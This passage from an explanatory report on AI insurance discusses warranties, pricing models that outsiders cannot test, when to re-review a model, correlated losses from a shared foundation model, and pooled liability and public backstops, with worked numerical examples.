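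The firm should therefore find out which company in the developer's group is giving the warranty and what that company owns. It can ask for a guarantee from the parent company, or for money to be held in escrow by an independent party until the warranty expires. It could also ask for protection under the developer's own insurance, but this may fail when the firm needs it, because if the developer gave its insurer the same false answer, the insurer may rescind that policy too.

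### Pricing a model that outsiders can't test

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, argued in a June report that such restrictions make AI risk harder to price.

Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) summarises Gallagher Re's criticisms of the benchmarks insurers would otherwise rely on. These benchmarks measure how well a model performs on fixed tasks but provide little information about how it fails in use. Current methods also don't measure whether a failure would affect many insured companies at the same time. If two models each scored 98%, an insurer would much rather cover one whose errors were scattered at random than one that made the same error for every client on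 the same day.

An insurer can set a cautious price for a model that cannot be independently evaluated, but the client then pays extra for the insurer's ignorance. Weil notes that insurers covered satellite launches before there was any record of losses, and nuclear reactors before one had melted down. Ed Pocock of Gallagher Re therefore seems to go too far in concluding that "if a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced" (quoted in Mixides, 2026, *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*).

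For example, an insurer may think the yearly chance of a $5 million claim is between 1% and 6%. If it charges for the worst case, the client pays $300,000, before the insurer's costs and profit. If independent tests lowered the top of that range to 2%, the charge would fall to $100,000. The developer's refusal to allow the tests would cost this one client $200,000 a year.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that nuclear insurers have varied their premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports. The paper argues that AI insurers should likewise charge meaningfully less when a client gives evaluators deeper access.

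### When the firm should check again

All the findings in the schedule apply to one version of the model at one time, so the contract should list the events that require a new review and specify what happens until that review is finished.

| Event | Why the old finding may no longer hold | What the contract could require |
|---|---|---|
| New checkpoint | Scores, refusals and capabilities may all have changed | The firm reruns a short set of tests before customers get the new version |
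| New tools, such as a web browser or the ability to make payments | A wrong answer can become a harmful action | The tool stays off until the firm has tested the model with it |
| Release of the weights | Anyone can run a copy without the developer's filters | The firm reprices the risk of misuse as if those filters didn't exist |
| Serious incident | The earlier tests may have missed a fault | The developer supplies the logs within five days, and the firm may suspend sales |
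| Lapsed test | The evidence is too old, even if nobody has changed the model | The developer has 30 days to arrange a new test, after which the firm may stop selling |

Weil would also have insurers reassess a developer whose models showed capabilities beyond those already evaluated, but handle ordinary updates under the existing policy. This would save much work, but someone has to test an update to know whether it is ordinary, as the newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview showed. A short test of every checkpoint, with a full review if the results have changed, seems a reasonable compromise.

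The firm also needs the right to keep selling the old version during a review. Without it, the firm would have to choose between supplying a model it hasn't tested and cutting off its customers.

The test results behind a one-year insurance policy can be out of date before the policy ends. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, an insurer that tested an agent on two-hour tasks in January could be covering one that completes 16-hour tasks by the following January. If the insurer retested every three months, the length of task the agent could complete would grow by only about 70% between tests.

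Trout and colleagues recommend quarterly tests and a full audit every year. They also suggest that an insurer could refuse a claim if the client's certification had lapsed, as sometimes happens in cyber insurance. Trout and two co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which maintains one of the certification standards they discuss, and they disclose this conflict of interest.

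A lapsed certificate could leave victims unpaid even if the lapse had nothing to do with their injuries. If the client missed a test for hacking ability and the model then defamed somebody, taking the test wouldn't have prevented the harm. The Rotterdam firm should ask its insurer to refuse claims only when the missed test might have revealed the problem that caused the loss. It should also make sure that if the insurer ends the policy after a review, the policy still covers claims over what the model did before that date.

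### When one fault causes many claims

Insurance works well when clients suffer losses at different times. Suppose an insurer sells 200 policies with limits of $5 million each and charges $150,000 a year for each, collecting $30 million a year in premiums. If each client has a 2% chance of a full loss every year, the insurer should expect four claims a year, or $20 million. If the losses are independent, claims would exceed premiums in about one year in nine, and they would exceed $50 million less than once in 300 years.

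Now suppose all 200 clients use the same foundation model, and one fault in it causes a full loss for 30% of them. The insurer then owes 60 × $5 million, or $300 million, which is ten years of premiums.

If such a fault has a one-in-15 chance of appearing in any year and nothing else causes claims, each client's chance of a loss is still 2%, and the insurer's average yearly loss is still $20 million. But the insurer has about a 71% chance of going five years without a claim. It might well conclude that it was charging too much and cut its prices. When the fault did appear, the insurer would need $270 million on top of that year's premiums. If it had only $100 million on top of them, its clients would get 43 cents per dollar claimed.

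Selling more policies on the same model makes this worse. With 2,000 policies, premiums would rise to $300 million and the loss from one fault to $3 billion. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that failures of AI agents built on a shared model are almost perfectly correlated, so an insurer should not count insuring many of them as diversification. The assumed 30% is less extreme because clients use a model for different things and some would escape the fault.

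Nobody knows what percentage of clients a single fault would hit. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) points out that there is no record of AI catastrophes to base an estimate on, and suggests using cloud outages, software supply-chain failures and faulty model updates instead. An insurer should at least calculate the loss at several percentages. In the example, a fault that hit 10% of clients would cost $100 million, and one that hit 60% would cost $600 million.

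Spreading the policies over four models, with 50 on each, would reduce the loss from a fault in one model to $75 million. But three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so an insurer may struggle to find enough clients who use other providers' models. Models may also share faults, for example if their developers trained them on the same flawed data.

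For now, insurers mostly reduce the danger by setting low policy limits and excluding large-scale failures of the model provider. Some policies may also cap the total paid for a single event. If the insurer in the example had capped its payments for any one fault at $60 million, each of the 60 clients would get $1 million instead of the $5 million its policy appeared to provide. The Rotterdam firm should look for such a cap and check how the policy defines one event, because a fault that persists through three updates could count as one event or three.

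The firm has the same problem on a smaller scale, since all its customers for this model would suffer from the same fault. With a cap of €500,000 per customer, the firm would owe €20 million if 40 customers claimed the full amount, so it also needs a cap on the total.

### Losses too large for private insurers

Some losses would be too large for any insurer or developer to pay. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and thinks an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more.

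Weil proposes making every leading AI developer liable for part of any catastrophe that one of them causes. American nuclear law has a similar rule. After a serious accident at one reactor, the Price-Anderson Act requires the operators of all the others to contribute to the cost.

Suppose five developers can each pay $20 billion, and one of them causes $80 billion in damage. Without a pool, the victims get $20 billion. If the developers pool their liability and each pays a fifth of the loss, the victims get the full $80 billion. The developer at fault then pays $16 billion instead of $20 billion, so it has slightly less reason to be careful. But its four rivals each stand to lose $16 billion too, so they have a strong reason to care how safe its models are.

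But rivals can't easily inspect each other's models. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses a dedicated insurer for catastrophic AI risks, possibly a mutual, which its clients would own. Developers could lend it engineers, as nuclear companies do. Such an insurer would know far more about AI than an ordinary one, but the companies it inspects would own it and might press it to charge too little. The paper proposes requiring the insurer to have a high financial strength rating, partly so that it could resist this pressure.

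Investors could take some of the risk through catastrophe bonds, which pay them interest but let the insurer keep their money if a defined disaster occurs. For a hurricane, the definition can use wind speed. Leung and colleagues explain that AI has no comparable measure, since a long outage might cause few insured losses and a subtle fault might cause many.

The last resort is a public backstop, under which the government pays part of any loss above a certain size. The United States has had one for terrorism since insurers withdrew cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It limits total payments to $100 billion a year, and Weil suggests that Congress could choose a different limit for AI.

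The main objection is that insurers have less reason to check a risk if someone else will pay for the losses. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) acknowledges that insurers' usual tools, such as monitoring and charging riskier clients more, reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Leung and colleagues compare six arrangements and rate the public backstop as the most vulnerable to it.

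How much a backstop weakens the incentive depends on its terms. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion loss, and a $20 million audit would halve that chance. An insurer that had to pay the whole loss would cut its expected payout by $50 million by ordering the audit. If the government paid 80% of everything above $1 billion, the insurer's share of the loss would fall to $2.8 billion and the audit would cut its expected payout by only $14 million, so it would skip the audit.

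But an insurer with only $2 billion in capital would skip the audit with or without the backstop. It can't lose more than $2 billion, so the audit would save it only $10 million. The backstop would get victims paid without making that insurer less careful. For insurers that could afford a larger loss, the government could pay a smaller share. If it paid 50% instead of 80%, the insurer would have $5.5 billion at stake and the audit would save it $27.5 million, enough to justify doing it.
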